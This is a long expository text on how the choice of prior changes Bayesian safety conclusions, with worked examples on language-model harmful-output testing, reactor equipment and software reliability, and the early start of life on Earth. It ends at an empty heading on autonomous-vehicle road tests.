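Suppose another evaluator works with a different scale, θ = g(p), and applies Jeffreys's rule there. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is its slope with respect to p divided by g′(p). The Fisher information is an average of squared slopes, so

I(θ) = I(p) / g′(p)².

Taking square roots gives

√I(θ) = √I(p) ÷ |g′(p)|.

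This is the change-of-variables formula, with √I(p) as the density of p, so the two evaluators have the same prior, expressed on different scales. For example, the slope of ln p is 1/p, so the rule gives a density on the log scale proportional to √(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying by 1/p converts this back to the ordinary scale and gives Beta(1/2, 1/2) again.

The rule thus removes the disagreement between evaluators who start from p, its odds or its logarithm. But this agreement doesn't show that the resulting prior describes language models or pumps well. Evaluators would also agree if a regulator told them all to start with a flat prior on p and convert it to whatever scale they liked. Kass and Wasserman note in their 1996 review, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, that other rules have the same invariance. Jeffreys used a flat prior on p when testing hypotheses about a probability.

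The Jeffreys prior is also open to the objection that Winkler and colleagues raised against symmetric priors for a rare harm. Atwood calls it ridiculous to start from an average of 50% for reliable equipment, since that means expecting a standby system to be out of service half the time.

### The pass threshold

With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior after n clean trials is Beta(1/2, n + 1/2). It takes 191 clean trials for the probability that p is at most 1% to reach 95%, compared with 298 for a flat prior on p. A flat prior on the square root of p also requires 191, because the Jeffreys prior is flat on the arcsine of that square root, and the two are almost equal when p is small. If one answer is harmful, the Jeffreys prior requires 390 trials, about halfway between the 300 for a flat prior on the log-odds and the 472 for a flat prior on p.

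Statisticians have other reasons for favouring the rule. Kass and Wasserman report that, under certain conditions, a one-sided 95% bound from the Jeffreys prior contains the true value close to 95% of the time. The error shrinks as 1/n, where n is the sample size, whereas for other priors it generally shrinks only as 1/√n. However, this result is for large samples, and the running example is effectively a small one because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce only about two harmful outputs on average in the test. Such a model has a 14.7% chance of producing 191 clean answers and passing, rather than about 5%.

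### Dependence on the sampling plan

The Fisher information is an average over all the results that a test could produce, so it depends on when the evaluator would stop. Suppose the plan is to continue until the first harmful output. This takes 1/p trials on average, and multiplying by the information in each trial gives 1/(p²(1 − p)). The Jeffreys prior for this plan is therefore proportional to

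1 / (p√(1 − p)).

This prior has infinite weight near zero, like the flat prior on ln p without a floor. The prior is the same if testing stops after any other fixed number of harmful outputs.

Kass and Wasserman show that the order in which evaluators process the data can matter when they use the Jeffreys prior. Suppose one evaluator runs a fixed batch of 300 prompts and finds no harmful answers, and another tests until the first harmful answer, which comes on the 50th prompt. If they start with the first batch and the Jeffreys prior for its design, then update on the second, the probability that the model is tolerable is 92.9%, and the model fails. If they start with the second batch and the Jeffreys prior for its design, the probability is 97.0%, and the model passes.

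Many Bayesians object to this because it violates the *likelihood principle*, under which two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. Kass and Wasserman acknowledge a possible reply, that the choice of plan may itself reveal something about the rate. Lewis (2013), in *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships with New*, offers a different defence, treating the prior as a mathematical weighting that reflects how informative the data are at each rate, not as a description of anyone's beliefs. He therefore blames the inconsistency on the usual method of updating. He proposes multiplying the likelihoods of the two batches, adding their Fisher information, and calculating a new prior from the total. For the 350 answers, this gives a probability of 95.1% whichever batch comes first, just enough to pass.

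Lewis's method makes the order irrelevant, but the conclusion still depends on when the evaluator plans to stop testing. One evaluator might plan to stop at the first harmful output, so that the developer can fix the model, or after a set number of clean trials. The Jeffreys prior for this plan gives a pass threshold of about 160 clean trials. The threshold is 191 for an evaluator who plans to complete the test regardless of the results. The thresholds differ by about 30 trials even when both evaluators see only harmless outputs, because the prior depends on whether the evaluator would have stopped after a harmful one.

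Unlike the Jeffreys prior, a flat prior on p doesn't depend on when the evaluator plans to stop testing. A safety case that uses the Jeffreys prior therefore has to state the stopping rule. Otherwise a developer could change the pass threshold by describing the stopping plan differently after the test.

The prior also depends on what the evaluator records. If the grader notes only whether each conversation contained a harmful answer, the rule gives a Jeffreys prior on the conversation rate. With independent answers and at least 507 prompts per conversation, this prior gives more than 95% probability that p is at most 1%, so the model passes before any testing. This does not contradict the invariance proof, which covers changes of scale for a fixed set of possible results, because recording conversations instead of answers changes that set.

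### Priors as conventions

Jeffreys came to accept that the choice of prior might be a matter of convention. Kass and Wasserman quote his 1931 view that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns another is simply wrong. By 1955 he allowed that there might be many equally good methods, in which case scientists could choose between them by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely.

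Kass and Wasserman describe a similar change among statisticians generally. Few still argue that a particular prior represents ignorance. Most treat a standard prior more like the default setting in a computer program, to use when they don't have enough information to choose another. They compare defaults by how well they work in practice.

A convention helps a regulator by making results from different companies comparable and by preventing a company from selecting its prior after seeing the data, though rules on declaring priors in advance also address that risk. But choosing a prior differs from choosing a unit of measurement because it can change whether a model passes. Lengths convert exactly between metres and feet, so the choice of unit doesn't affect whether a ladder reaches a roof. After 250 clean trials, the Jeffreys prior gives a 97.5% probability that the model is tolerable, while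 a flat prior on p gives 92.0%. Agreeing to use the Jeffreys prior would settle which figure to report, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to be 97.5% confident that the model is tolerable.

Kass and Wasserman warn that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknown quantities. With large samples, they consider Jeffreys's rule a reasonable choice and call it "the default among the defaults", though they admit that it can be hard to know whether a sample is large enough. Comparing the results of two default priors is a simple check, but it may reveal more about the priors than about the data. They think the only completely reliable way to learn how a suitable informed prior would change the results is to use one.

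### Fixing the mean from outside evidence

The standby system shows why engineers wanted a more informed prior than the Jeffreys prior. The assessment's customer asked whether the system's reliability had changed over the seven years. The injection valve had no failures in 16 demands in 1987 and none in two demands in 1993. With the Jeffreys prior, its estimated probability of failure per demand is 2.9% for 1987 and 16.7% for 1993. The smaller number of demands alone makes the valve seem almost six times as likely to fail in 1993.

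Atwood's solution is the *constrained noninformative prior*. The engineers choose its mean from what they know about similar equipment, and otherwise keep the prior as close as possible to flat on the arcsine scale. "As close as possible" means having the greatest entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The resulting density is proportional to

e^(bp) p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2),

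where b is whatever number produces the chosen mean. If b is zero, this is the ordinary Jeffreys prior, while negative values move probability towards low rates.

Since this formula is awkward to use, Atwood tabulates beta distributions with the same mean and variance. For a mean of 2%, the approximation is Beta(0.469, 22.99). With this prior, the estimates for the valve are 1.2% in 1987 and 1.8% in 1993, so most of the false trend disappears. For small means, the prior is roughly equivalent to observing half a failure in enough demands to give the chosen mean, which is about 25 demands for a mean of 2% and about 500 for a mean of 0.1%.

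The method therefore gives more weight to the prior when the chosen mean is lower, even if the evidence for that mean is no better. In the running example, a mean of 1% gives a Beta(0.485, 48) prior, and the model needs 140 clean trials to pass. With a mean of 0.5%, it needs 92. With a mean of 0.25% or lower, it passes before its first trial. Atwood notes that if the mean is itself an estimate, the prior should also reflect the uncertainty in it, but his basic method doesn't do this.

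*Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010) describes the constrained prior as the most common choice among priors that use a little outside information. PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for probabilistic risk assessment. The paper tests the prior on a pump with an expected failure probability of 0.1%. If the pump fails in 25 of 50 demands, the posterior mean is only about 5%, while the ordinary Jeffreys prior gives 50%. The constrained prior gives almost no probability to high failure rates, so even 25 failures move the estimate too little.

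This problem would arise in a safety case with much weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator expects a harmful-output rate of 0.1%, based on an earlier model, and the new model gives one harmful answer in 50. The observed rate of 2% is twice the tolerable rate of 1%, but the constrained prior still gives a 98.8% probability that the new model's rate is tolerable, compared with 20% under the ordinary Jeffreys prior.

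Atwood's prior still depends on the choice of scale. Kelly and colleagues point out that entropy has no unique definition for a continuous quantity, and Atwood measures it relative to the Jeffreys prior. Measuring it relative to a flat prior on p gives a prior that falls off exponentially as p rises. With the same mean of 1%, this prior raises the pass threshold from 140 clean trials to about 198.

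Kelly and colleagues compare the constrained prior with others that let the estimate rise more when failures are frequent. One is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, on the log-odds scale. With no failures or one in 50 demands, the pump's estimated failure rate stays fairly low. With two or more, the data largely determine the estimate. Another option mixes two beta distributions, one for a pump in good condition and one for a degraded pump. In their example, the degraded state has a prior probability of 1% and a failure rate of 1%, ten times the overall average. If the pump fails in ten of 50 demands, the estimate is 5.75%, the same as if the engineers had known from the start that the pump was degraded. The mixture would suit an evaluator who expects a new model to resemble the last one but allows for a faulty training run. However, it requires choosing five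 numbers, which Kelly and colleagues consider a significant practical disadvantage.

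## The early start of life on Earth

Scientists know of only one planet where life began. Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) dates the oldest undisputed microfossils to 3.465 billion years ago, and the oldest possible trace of life, carbon inside zircon crystals, to 4.1 billion years ago. Life seems to have appeared soon after conditions allowed it, and researchers have disagreed since 2002 about whether this means it starts easily on any planet like the early Earth. They use similar models and dates, and much of the disagreement comes from the scale on which each makes the prior flat.

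### A flat prior on the chance of life

Our existence alone is weak evidence about how easily life starts, because we would find ourselves on a planet with life even if there were only one. Lineweaver and Davis (2002) argued that the speed with which life appeared on Earth is stronger evidence. They compared it to a daily lottery. Suppose we pick a gambler at random from those who won within 12 days. If this gambler won within the first three days, the lottery is probably not very hard to win.

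For Earth, they took 600 million years as an upper limit on the time life needed to appear. Let q be the chance that life starts on an Earth-like planet within one such period, and suppose that Earth is a random member of the planets where it started within two. The probability that it started in the first period is then

q / (1 − (1 − q)²) = 1 / (2 − q).

With a flat prior on q, Lineweaver and Davis concluded with 95% confidence that life starts on more than 13% of Earth-like planets within about a billion years.

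According to the formula, little of this confidence comes from the evidence. An early start has a probability of 1/2 if life is extremely rare and 1 if life is certain, so observing one can at most double the odds that life is common rather than rare. Before any evidence, the flat prior on q gives a 95% probability that life starts on more than 9.75% of planets. With a flat prior on the logarithm of q and a minimum q of one in a million, the same evidence leaves a 77% probability that the share is below 13%.

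Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, objected that a flat prior on q is far from uninformative. It makes a value between 0.49 and 0.51 as plausible as one between 0 and 0.02, and it gives almost no weight to values such as one in a million. Brewer preferred a flat prior on the logarithm of the average waiting time for life, partly because this prior stays the same whatever unit of time we use. Norton criticised the same argument from units in Jaynes.

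Brewer assumed that life could have appeared at any time in a span of 4.3 billion years and took 250 million. The waiting time that fits this best is also 250 million years, but the observation is only about six times as probable with that waiting time as with an endlessly long one. Brewer's posterior therefore has infinite weight on long waiting times unless other evidence sets an upper limit. He concluded that life might have started only once in the universe, in which case its early start was moderately lucky.

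### Three priors on a constant rate

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, examined the effect of the prior more systematically. In their model, life starts on a habitable planet at a constant rate of λ times per billion years, so the probability that it starts within t billion years is 1 − e^(−λt). They also require that observers exist. Evolution needs some minimum time to produce creatures that wonder about their origins, so life must have started early enough to leave that time. If life appeared within s billion years of the planet becoming habitable, and the deadline was d billion years, the likelihood is

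(1 − e^(−λs)) / (1 − e^(−λd)).

For very high rates this is close to 1, and for very low rates it is close to s/d. The evidence can therefore favour a high rate over a low one by a factor of about d/s. Spiegel and Turner's optimistic dates, with s = 0.2 and d = 3, give a factor of 15, while their conservative cases, with s = 0.8 and d = 0.9, give only 1.1. The factor would be 300 if life had appeared within ten million years, but they know of no direct evidence for that.

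They tried priors that are flat on the rate, on its logarithm and on its reciprocal, all with an upper limit of 1,000 starts per billion years. The last two also need a floor. Spiegel and Turner used 10^−3, 10^−11 and 10^−22 starts per billion years, which correspond roughly to life starting once per 200 stars, once in our galaxy and once in the observable universe. They present most of their results as curves, but their formula gives these probabilities that λ is below one start per billion years:

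| Flat prior on | Floor | Before the evidence | After, optimistic dates | After, conservative dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | none | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Logarithm of rate | 10^−3 | 50% | 9% | 47% |
| Logarithm of rate | 10^−11 | 79% | 24% | 77% |
| Logarithm of rate | 10^−22 | 88% | 38% | 87% |
| Reciprocal of rate | 10^−3 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

With the highest floor, the article reports about 12% for a flat prior on the logarithm, slightly more than its formula gives. With the two lower floors, a flat prior on the reciprocal gives practically 100% before and after updating.

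Someone with a flat prior on the rate starts out almost certain that life begins easily, and someone with a flat prior on its reciprocal starts out almost certain that it doesn't. The evidence changes neither conclusion. Spiegel and Turner think the choice of prior also explains Lineweaver and Davis's result, because their flat prior on q is nearly a flat prior on the rate when the rate is low.

They consider the logarithm the most appropriate scale for someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the rate. On that scale the evidence affects the result, at least with the optimistic dates, but the floor does too. With the lowest floor, the posterior still gives an 18% probability that life starts less than once per galaxy, a possibility the highest floor excludes before any evidence is considered.

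*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* encounters the same problem with later steps in evolution, because the fossil record fits long and extremely long waiting times equally well. It suggests asking how restrictive a prior would have to be to reverse the conclusion, and whether such a prior would be reasonable. With Spiegel and Turner's optimistic dates, someone with a flat prior on the logarithm would have to rule out average waiting times above about 18 billion years to be 95% confident that life starts more than once per billion years, and no theory of life's origin yet justifies such a limit.

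### Kipping's choice of prior

One response is to stop estimating the rate itself. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, kept the flat prior on the logarithm but measured only how much new evidence would change the posterior. They found that older fossils would add almost nothing if laboratory experiments had already shown that the rate was at most a few starts per billion years. But their forecast for a survey of other planets still depended on the prior's floor. They expected life on most Earth-like planets with the highest floor, but on far fewer with lower floors.

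In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) rejected the flat prior on the logarithm of the rate at which life appears, because nobody can choose the rate's lower limit objectively. He instead considered f, the fraction of times life would appear if we could rerun Earth's history repeatedly. He wanted a prior that was fair, with equal probability above and below one half, and unbiased, with a mean of one half. Of the many priors that meet both conditions, he chose Beta(1/2, 1/2), which needs no such limit and is the prior that Jeffreys's rule gives for a trial with two outcomes.

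This removes the arbitrary floor, but before any evidence is considered, the prior still nearly rules out rare life, the possibility that worried Brewer. It gives rates below one start per galaxy a probability of only about one in 200,000, compared with 44% under a flat prior on the logarithm with the lowest floor.

Jeffreys's rule doesn't single out this prior either. Kipping applied it to a trial that records only whether life appears during the habitable period. If the trial instead records how long life takes to appear, with no time limit, the Fisher information is 1/λ². Its square root is 1/λ, so the rule gives the flat prior on the logarithm of λ that Kipping rejected. The evidence in this dispute consists of dates, so the first kind of trial isn't obviously the right one.

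### Odds without a prior on the rate

Kipping's main result compares two extreme hypotheses, that life typically starts much faster than it had to on Earth and that it typically starts much more slowly. This comparison doesn't use the prior on f. He also treats the time intelligence takes to evolve as unknown, whereas Spiegel and Turner fixed a minimum.

Let T be the length of the habitable period and s the time by which the first evidence of life appears. If life and intelligence are both slow to arise, all pairs of waiting times that add up to less than T are about equally probable. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with area T²/2. The pairs that match Earth's history fill a square with area s², so their probability is 2s²/T². If life starts almost immediately, only the waiting time for intelligence has to match, which has a probability of s/T. Dividing the second probability by the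 first gives

T / (2s).

Kipping took T to be 5.3 billion years, of which 0.9 billion are still to come. Based on the carbon in zircon, s is about 0.3 and the ratio is 8.7. Based on the undisputed microfossils, s is 0.94, so the square extends slightly beyond the triangle and the corrected formula gives a ratio of 2.8. The ratio is higher if intelligence typically evolves faster, so Kipping presents these figures as minimums. Averaging over the possible speeds of evolution raises them to about 9.5 and 3.1, with either a Jeffreys or a flat prior on those speeds.

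These ratios equal the odds in favour of a fast start only if the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, as Kipping acknowledges. Someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 against a fast start would still think a slow start much more likely. Spiegel and Turner had already calculated a similar ratio, and their optimistic figure of 15 is higher than Kipping's 8.7. They correctly concluded that the evidence doesn't rule out very low rates, and Kipping correctly stressed that it favours high ones.

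### Earlier dates for life

The ratio also depends on which evidence of early life we accept. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the calculation after a genetic study dated the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all present life descends, to 4.2 billion years ago. The table shows the ratio for four dates, and the resulting probability of a fast start for two people with different prior odds:

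| Earliest evidence accepted | Billion years ago | Ratio | Prior odds 1 to 1 | Prior odds 100 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian microfossils | 3.465 | 2.8 | 74% | 3% |
| Greenland stromatolites | 3.7 | 3.8 | 79% | 4% |
| Carbon in zircon | 4.1 | 8.7 | 90% | 8% |
| Common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 | 93% | 12% |

Stromatolites are layered structures built by microbes. By convention, a ratio above 10 counts as strong evidence, and only the date for the common ancestor gives a ratio that high. With that date, Kipping found that the ratio stays above 10 however long Earth remains habitable. It is still about 10 even if intelligence evolved faster and an unknown civilisation already existed 535 million years ago.

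The date is less certain. Its 95% interval extends to about 4.09 billion years ago, and at that date the ratio falls to 8.4. Kipping warns that the date may not stand up to scrutiny, and that life starting quickly on Earth wouldn't mean that life is common if planets like the early Earth are rare.

Kipping's reply therefore still depends on prior assumptions, though different ones. His ratio avoids a prior on the rate but needs prior odds between the two extremes, and his prior on f depends on what we count as a trial. If the dates are correct, the improvement from 2.8 to 13 is progress, because people should revise their prior odds by the same factor whatever those odds are, but it isn't enough to make them agree.

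### What would bring the priors together

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows that Brewer's and Kipping's likelihoods are compatible and differ in what they treat as evidence. Brewer took the present date as given, while Kipping counted it as additional evidence because observers could have appeared later in the habitable period. If that period lasts ten billion years and 4.5 billion have passed, counting the present date as evidence can favour a high rate by up to a further factor of 2.2.

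Brewer and colleagues add the fact that any observers exist at all. If the universe has N habitable planets, this multiplies the likelihood by

1 − e^(−NλT).

The factor is close to 1 unless λ is so low that life would probably have started nowhere, and it falls to zero as λ does. It therefore acts as a floor on the logarithmic scale, at roughly the rate that would produce one start of life in the whole universe. This gives a reason for a floor, but that floor is close to the lowest one Spiegel and Turner tried. Brewer and colleagues therefore conclude that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out life being very rare.

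A second, independent start of life would be much more informative. Spiegel and Turner consider a discovery that life arose separately on Mars within half a billion years, at the same rate λ as on Earth. Our existence didn't depend on finding life there, so the likelihood gains a factor of 1 − e^(−λ/2) with no correction for observers. For low rates this factor is proportional to λ, so a prior that is flat on the logarithmic scale no longer needs a floor, as happened after the first harmful output in the language-model evaluation. With the optimistic dates for Earth, the probability of less than one start per billion years falls to about 1% for all three floors. With a flat prior on 1/λ, that probability would still depend on the floor, at 45% with the highest and 73% with the middle one.

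## Reactor protection software and 4,602 failure-free tests

In the early 1990s, regulators had to decide whether to license Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The decision depended partly on the software in its primary protection system, which has to shut the reactor down when sensor readings indicate danger. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. The reactor also had a simpler backup system without software, and a review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable. Regulators accepted this figure because of how the developers had built and analysed the software. Extensive testing came only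 later, and it supported the claim.

### One failure in 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence

How long does such a test have to be? Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case in which a reactor's owner offered to run 5,000 simulated demands, such as pipe breaks of various sizes, without a failure. Here a trial is one simulated demand, and p is the probability that the software fails on it. The tolerable rate is 0.1% and the required confidence is 99%. As in the language-model evaluation, a flat prior on p gives a probability of 1 − 0.999^(n + 1) that p is at most 0.1% after n clean trials. This reaches 99% when

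n + 1 ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9.

The pass threshold is therefore 4,602 clean trials. The original requirement of one failure in 10,000 would have taken 46,049.

Littlewood and Wright use the flat prior for an assessor with no information about the software. They concede in an appendix that an assessor who is indifferent between values of the failure rate per hour is not indifferent between values of p, the probability of failure per demand. If a demand lasts an hour, the hourly rate is −ln(1 − p), and a flat prior on that rate raises the number of failure-free tests required only from 4,602 to 4,603, which matches the classical bound. But a flat prior on ln p, with a floor of one in a million on p, would lower the number to about 1,900.

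### When the software fails a test

If the software fails during the test, the regulator will insist that the developers repair the fault. One could then treat the repaired software as new and require another 4,602 clean trials. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the evidence from the first failure. Software that repeats the same test enough times will eventually pass, whatever its failure rate.

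They assume instead that the repair leaves p unchanged, since nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to it. With a flat prior, the total number of trials required then depends only on the number of failures. It is 6,635 with one failure and 8,402 with two. If the software fails on the first demand, it needs another 6,634 clean trials, but if it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs only 2,033, so the second test is shorter than the first.

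Littlewood and Wright find this too lenient for safety-critical software, and they trace the problem to the form of the claim. They would rather know the probability that the software handles the next m demands without failing. After n clean trials, a flat prior on p gives

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 4,602 failure-free trials, the probability of no failure in the next 46 demands is 99.01%. Restoring that probability after one failure takes 9,229 trials in total, so even a failure on the 4,602nd demand requires another 4,627 failure-free trials.

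The predictive rule is stricter because it depends on the posterior mean of p, which roughly doubles, from 1/n to 2/n, when one of n trials fails. The 99% upper limit rises by only 44%, from about 4.6/n to 6.6/n. Neither rule accounts for a repair that makes the software worse, which Littlewood and Wright leave for later work. Retraining a language model after a harmful output could likewise make it worse.

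### The least favourable prior

A full prior gives a probability to every range of p, however narrow. Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to justify even one or two such probabilities. *Conservative Bayesian inference* works with a partial prior instead, and proceeds in four steps:

1. The assessor states the probability of a few ranges of p, and nothing else.
2. The assessor chooses the claim, for example that p is at most 0.1%.
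3. Within each range, the method puts all the probability on the single rate that does most damage to the claim, given the test results.
4. Bayes' rule updates this *least favourable prior*. If the software passes, it would also pass under every other prior that fits the stated probabilities.

Priors with one rate in each range are enough to find the lowest posterior probability. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) prove claims of this form in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They first replace any prior that fits the constraints with one that has a few separate points and gives the same posterior probability. They then move the points to where that probability is lowest.

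Suppose an assessor of the reactor software says only that p is at most 0.01% with probability 10%. After a clean test, the worst place for this 10% is at exactly 0.01%, because lower rates would make the clean result more probable. The worst place for the other 90% is just above 0.1%, where the claim is false but a clean test is still as probable as it can be. The software passes when

0.1 × 0.9999^n / (0.1 × 0.9999^n + 0.9 × 0.999^n) ≥ 0.99,

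which takes 7,543 clean trials.

Now suppose the assessor adds that p is above 1% with probability 80%. The threshold falls to 5,103, even though this belief seems unfavorable to the software. The 80% must now sit at 1% or higher rather than just above 0.1%, and a few thousand failure-free tests practically rule out such high rates. Only the remaining 10% can still sit just above the 0.1% limit. Adding a range can never raise the threshold, because it only removes priors from the set.

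Some partial priors can never lead to a pass. If the assessor says only that p is at most 0.1% with probability 90%, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% immediately above it. Testing can't distinguish these two rates, so the probability that p is at most 0.1% stays at 90% however many clean trials follow. To raise it, the assessor has to give some probability to a range that ends below the tolerable rate.

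No single prior is the least favourable for every claim, just as no scale is the most cautious one. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that p is at most 0.05%, and calculate the highest probability that the next demand fails. Before any testing, the least favourable prior puts the remaining 1% at p = 1, which gives a failure probability of 1.05%. Fifty demands without a failure rule out p = 1, so the least favourable prior then puts that 1% at about p = 2%, and the failure probability falls to 0.057%.

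### Partial priors that agree with the flat prior

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much longer a test has to be if the assessor holds only part of the flat prior. They used Littlewood and Wright's predictive claims and three ranges of p. The first range ends at one in a million. The second ends at one in 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000, depending on the setting, and the third covers everything above that. Each range has the probability that a flat prior on p gives it. The table shows the total number of trials, with the required probability of handling all the future demands in brackets:

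| Prior | No failures, next 46 demands (99.0%) | No failures, next 500 (90.2%) | No failures, next 1,000 (82.2%) | One failure, next 46 (99.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full flat prior | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 9,229 |
| Partial, second range to 1 in 10,000 | 46,861 | 49,322 | 51,882 | 52,320 |
| Partial, to 1 in 50,000 | 39,294 | 41,140 | 43,119 | 59,357 |
| Partial, to 1 in 100,000 | 40,440 | 42,247 | 44,174 | 62,567 |

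The figure of 52,320 is too low by the article's own definition. It comes from putting the second range's probability at the bottom of the range, one in a million. After one failure, putting that probability at the top of the range is worse for the software and raises the total to about 61,140.

With the partial priors, a clean test must be 8 to 11 times as long. Most of the increase comes from the third range, which holds at least 99.99% of the probability and extends to p = 1. In the first setting, the least favourable prior puts all of that probability on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. This is slightly worse than one in 4,600, the rate at which the software would have exactly the required chance of handling the next 46 demands. Such a prior is far from flat, since a flat prior gives only 0.1% to all rates below one in 1,000. If the assessor also states that 0.1%, the threshold drops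 from 46,861 to about 13,000. Salako and Muhammad point out that the result approaches that of the full prior as the ranges become finer.

A least favourable prior can therefore be one that the assessor would immediately reject. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the assessor review the priors that fit and exclude the unreasonable ones. The assessor must do this before seeing the test results, for the same reason that an evaluator might declare a set of priors in advance.

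A failure during testing can also make a pass impossible under a partial prior. The first range begins at zero, so the least favourable prior puts all of that range's probability at p = 0, which a single failure rules out. With only two ranges, the remaining probability can sit arbitrarily close to p = 1, and the guaranteed probability of handling future demands is zero however many clean trials follow. Three ranges avoid this, but as clean trials accumulate after a failure, the least favourable prior settles at the top of the second range. No amount of testing is enough for the next 46 demands unless that top is below one in 4,600.

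### Whether ranges avoid the choice of scale

The calculation doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If p is at most 0.01% with probability 10%, then the odds of failure are at most 1 to 9,999 with probability 10%, and the bound can be converted to a logarithm in the same way. The likelihood is also the same on every scale, so the search for the least favourable prior leads to the same failure rates.

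The stated probabilities are another matter. Those in Salako and Muhammad's table come from a prior that is flat on p, and a prior that is flat on another scale would supply different ones. The running example of the language model shows how much this matters. Suppose each evaluator takes a single number from a full prior, the probability that p is at most 0.1%, and discards the rest. The claim is still that p is at most 1%, with 95% confidence:

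| Source of the number | Probability that p is at most 0.1% | Pass threshold, full prior | Pass threshold, partial prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on p² | 0.0001% | 471 | 1,852 |
| Flat on p | 0.1% | 298 | 1,089 |
| Jeffreys prior | 2.0% | 191 | 755 |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 105 | 447 |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in a million | 50% | 59 | 326 |
| Flat on 1/p, floor 1 in a million | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |

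Every test that was already needed becomes about four to six times as long, but the order of the scales doesn't change. The evaluator with a flat prior on 1/p still passes the model without testing it. Conservative inference protects against unstated details of the prior, but not against a stated probability that came from an arbitrary scale.

The evaluator also has to decide where the ranges end. With the flat prior on p, moving the boundary from 0.1% to 0.5% raises the threshold from 1,089 to 1,636. If the probabilities come from a full prior, the evaluator has no reason to prefer one boundary over another, and could avoid choosing only by adding ranges until they reproduced the full prior.

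### Evidence about the design and the chance of perfection

The method makes more sense when the probabilities come from evidence about how the developers built the software. The boundary then lies wherever the evidence supports a statement, and a reviewer can examine the reasons for the number. For the reactor claim, the flat prior gives a probability of 0.01% that p is at most one in 10,000. An assessor with good evidence might put this at 50% or 90%. The table also shows the thresholds if the assessor gives the same probability to p being exactly zero. In both cases the assessor says nothing about the rest:

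| Stated probability | Threshold if it applies to p ≤ 1 in 10,000 | Threshold if it applies to p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 15,331 | 13,799 |
| 10% | 7,543 | 6,789 |
| 50% | 5,103 | 4,593 |
| 90% | 2,663 | 2,397 |

Engineers call the probability that p is exactly zero the *probability of perfection*. Perfect software never fails in its intended use, however long it runs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues argue that perfection can be easier to believe in than a tiny failure rate. Anyone who claims one failure in a billion seems to admit that the software has faults, and must then explain how they know the faults matter so little. A claim of possible perfection can rest on a design simple enough for its developers to have got it completely right. Bishop and colleagues add that formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, could also support such a claim.

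Allowing for perfection shortens the test only slightly for the claim in the table, but it makes more difference to stricter claims. An assessor whose lowest range ends at one in 10,000 can never support a limit below that, while one who gives even a small probability to perfection can support any limit after enough clean trials. A 99% probability of perfection is also enough to be 99% sure of no failures over a system's whole life, however many demands it faces. Without perfection, the same confidence requires p to be about one in 10,000 for 100 demands and about one in a million for 10,000 demands.

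Perfection can also help when a system has two parts and fails only if both fail. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe a result by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby for a system with a complex part and a simple part that may be perfect. If the complex part fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple part has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the whole system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The earlier evaluator with ten filters had to assume that the filters fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby make a weaker assumption, that the complex part's failures are independent of whether the simple part is perfect. Their bound holds even if an imperfect simple part fails every time the complex one does.

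An assessor still needs a way to estimate the probability of perfection. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) interprets it as the share of perfect programs among the programs a development process might produce. An assessor can then learn about it from earlier products of the same process. But even a good record leaves the share uncertain, because a program that has run for a long time without failing may still not be perfect.

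A language model is a poor candidate for perfection, both because it is far from simple and because of what Angell and colleagues found in their sampling experiment. The earlier evaluator, who gave 50% to p = 0 and spread the rest evenly, needed only 16 clean trials to show that p is at most 1%. An evaluator who gives the same 50% to p = 0 but assumes nothing about how the rest is spread needs 293. Most of the apparent benefit of possible perfection came from the flat prior on the other half. A single harmful output would also rule out p = 0, and the evaluator would then need to have already assumed something about the rates above zero.

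### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

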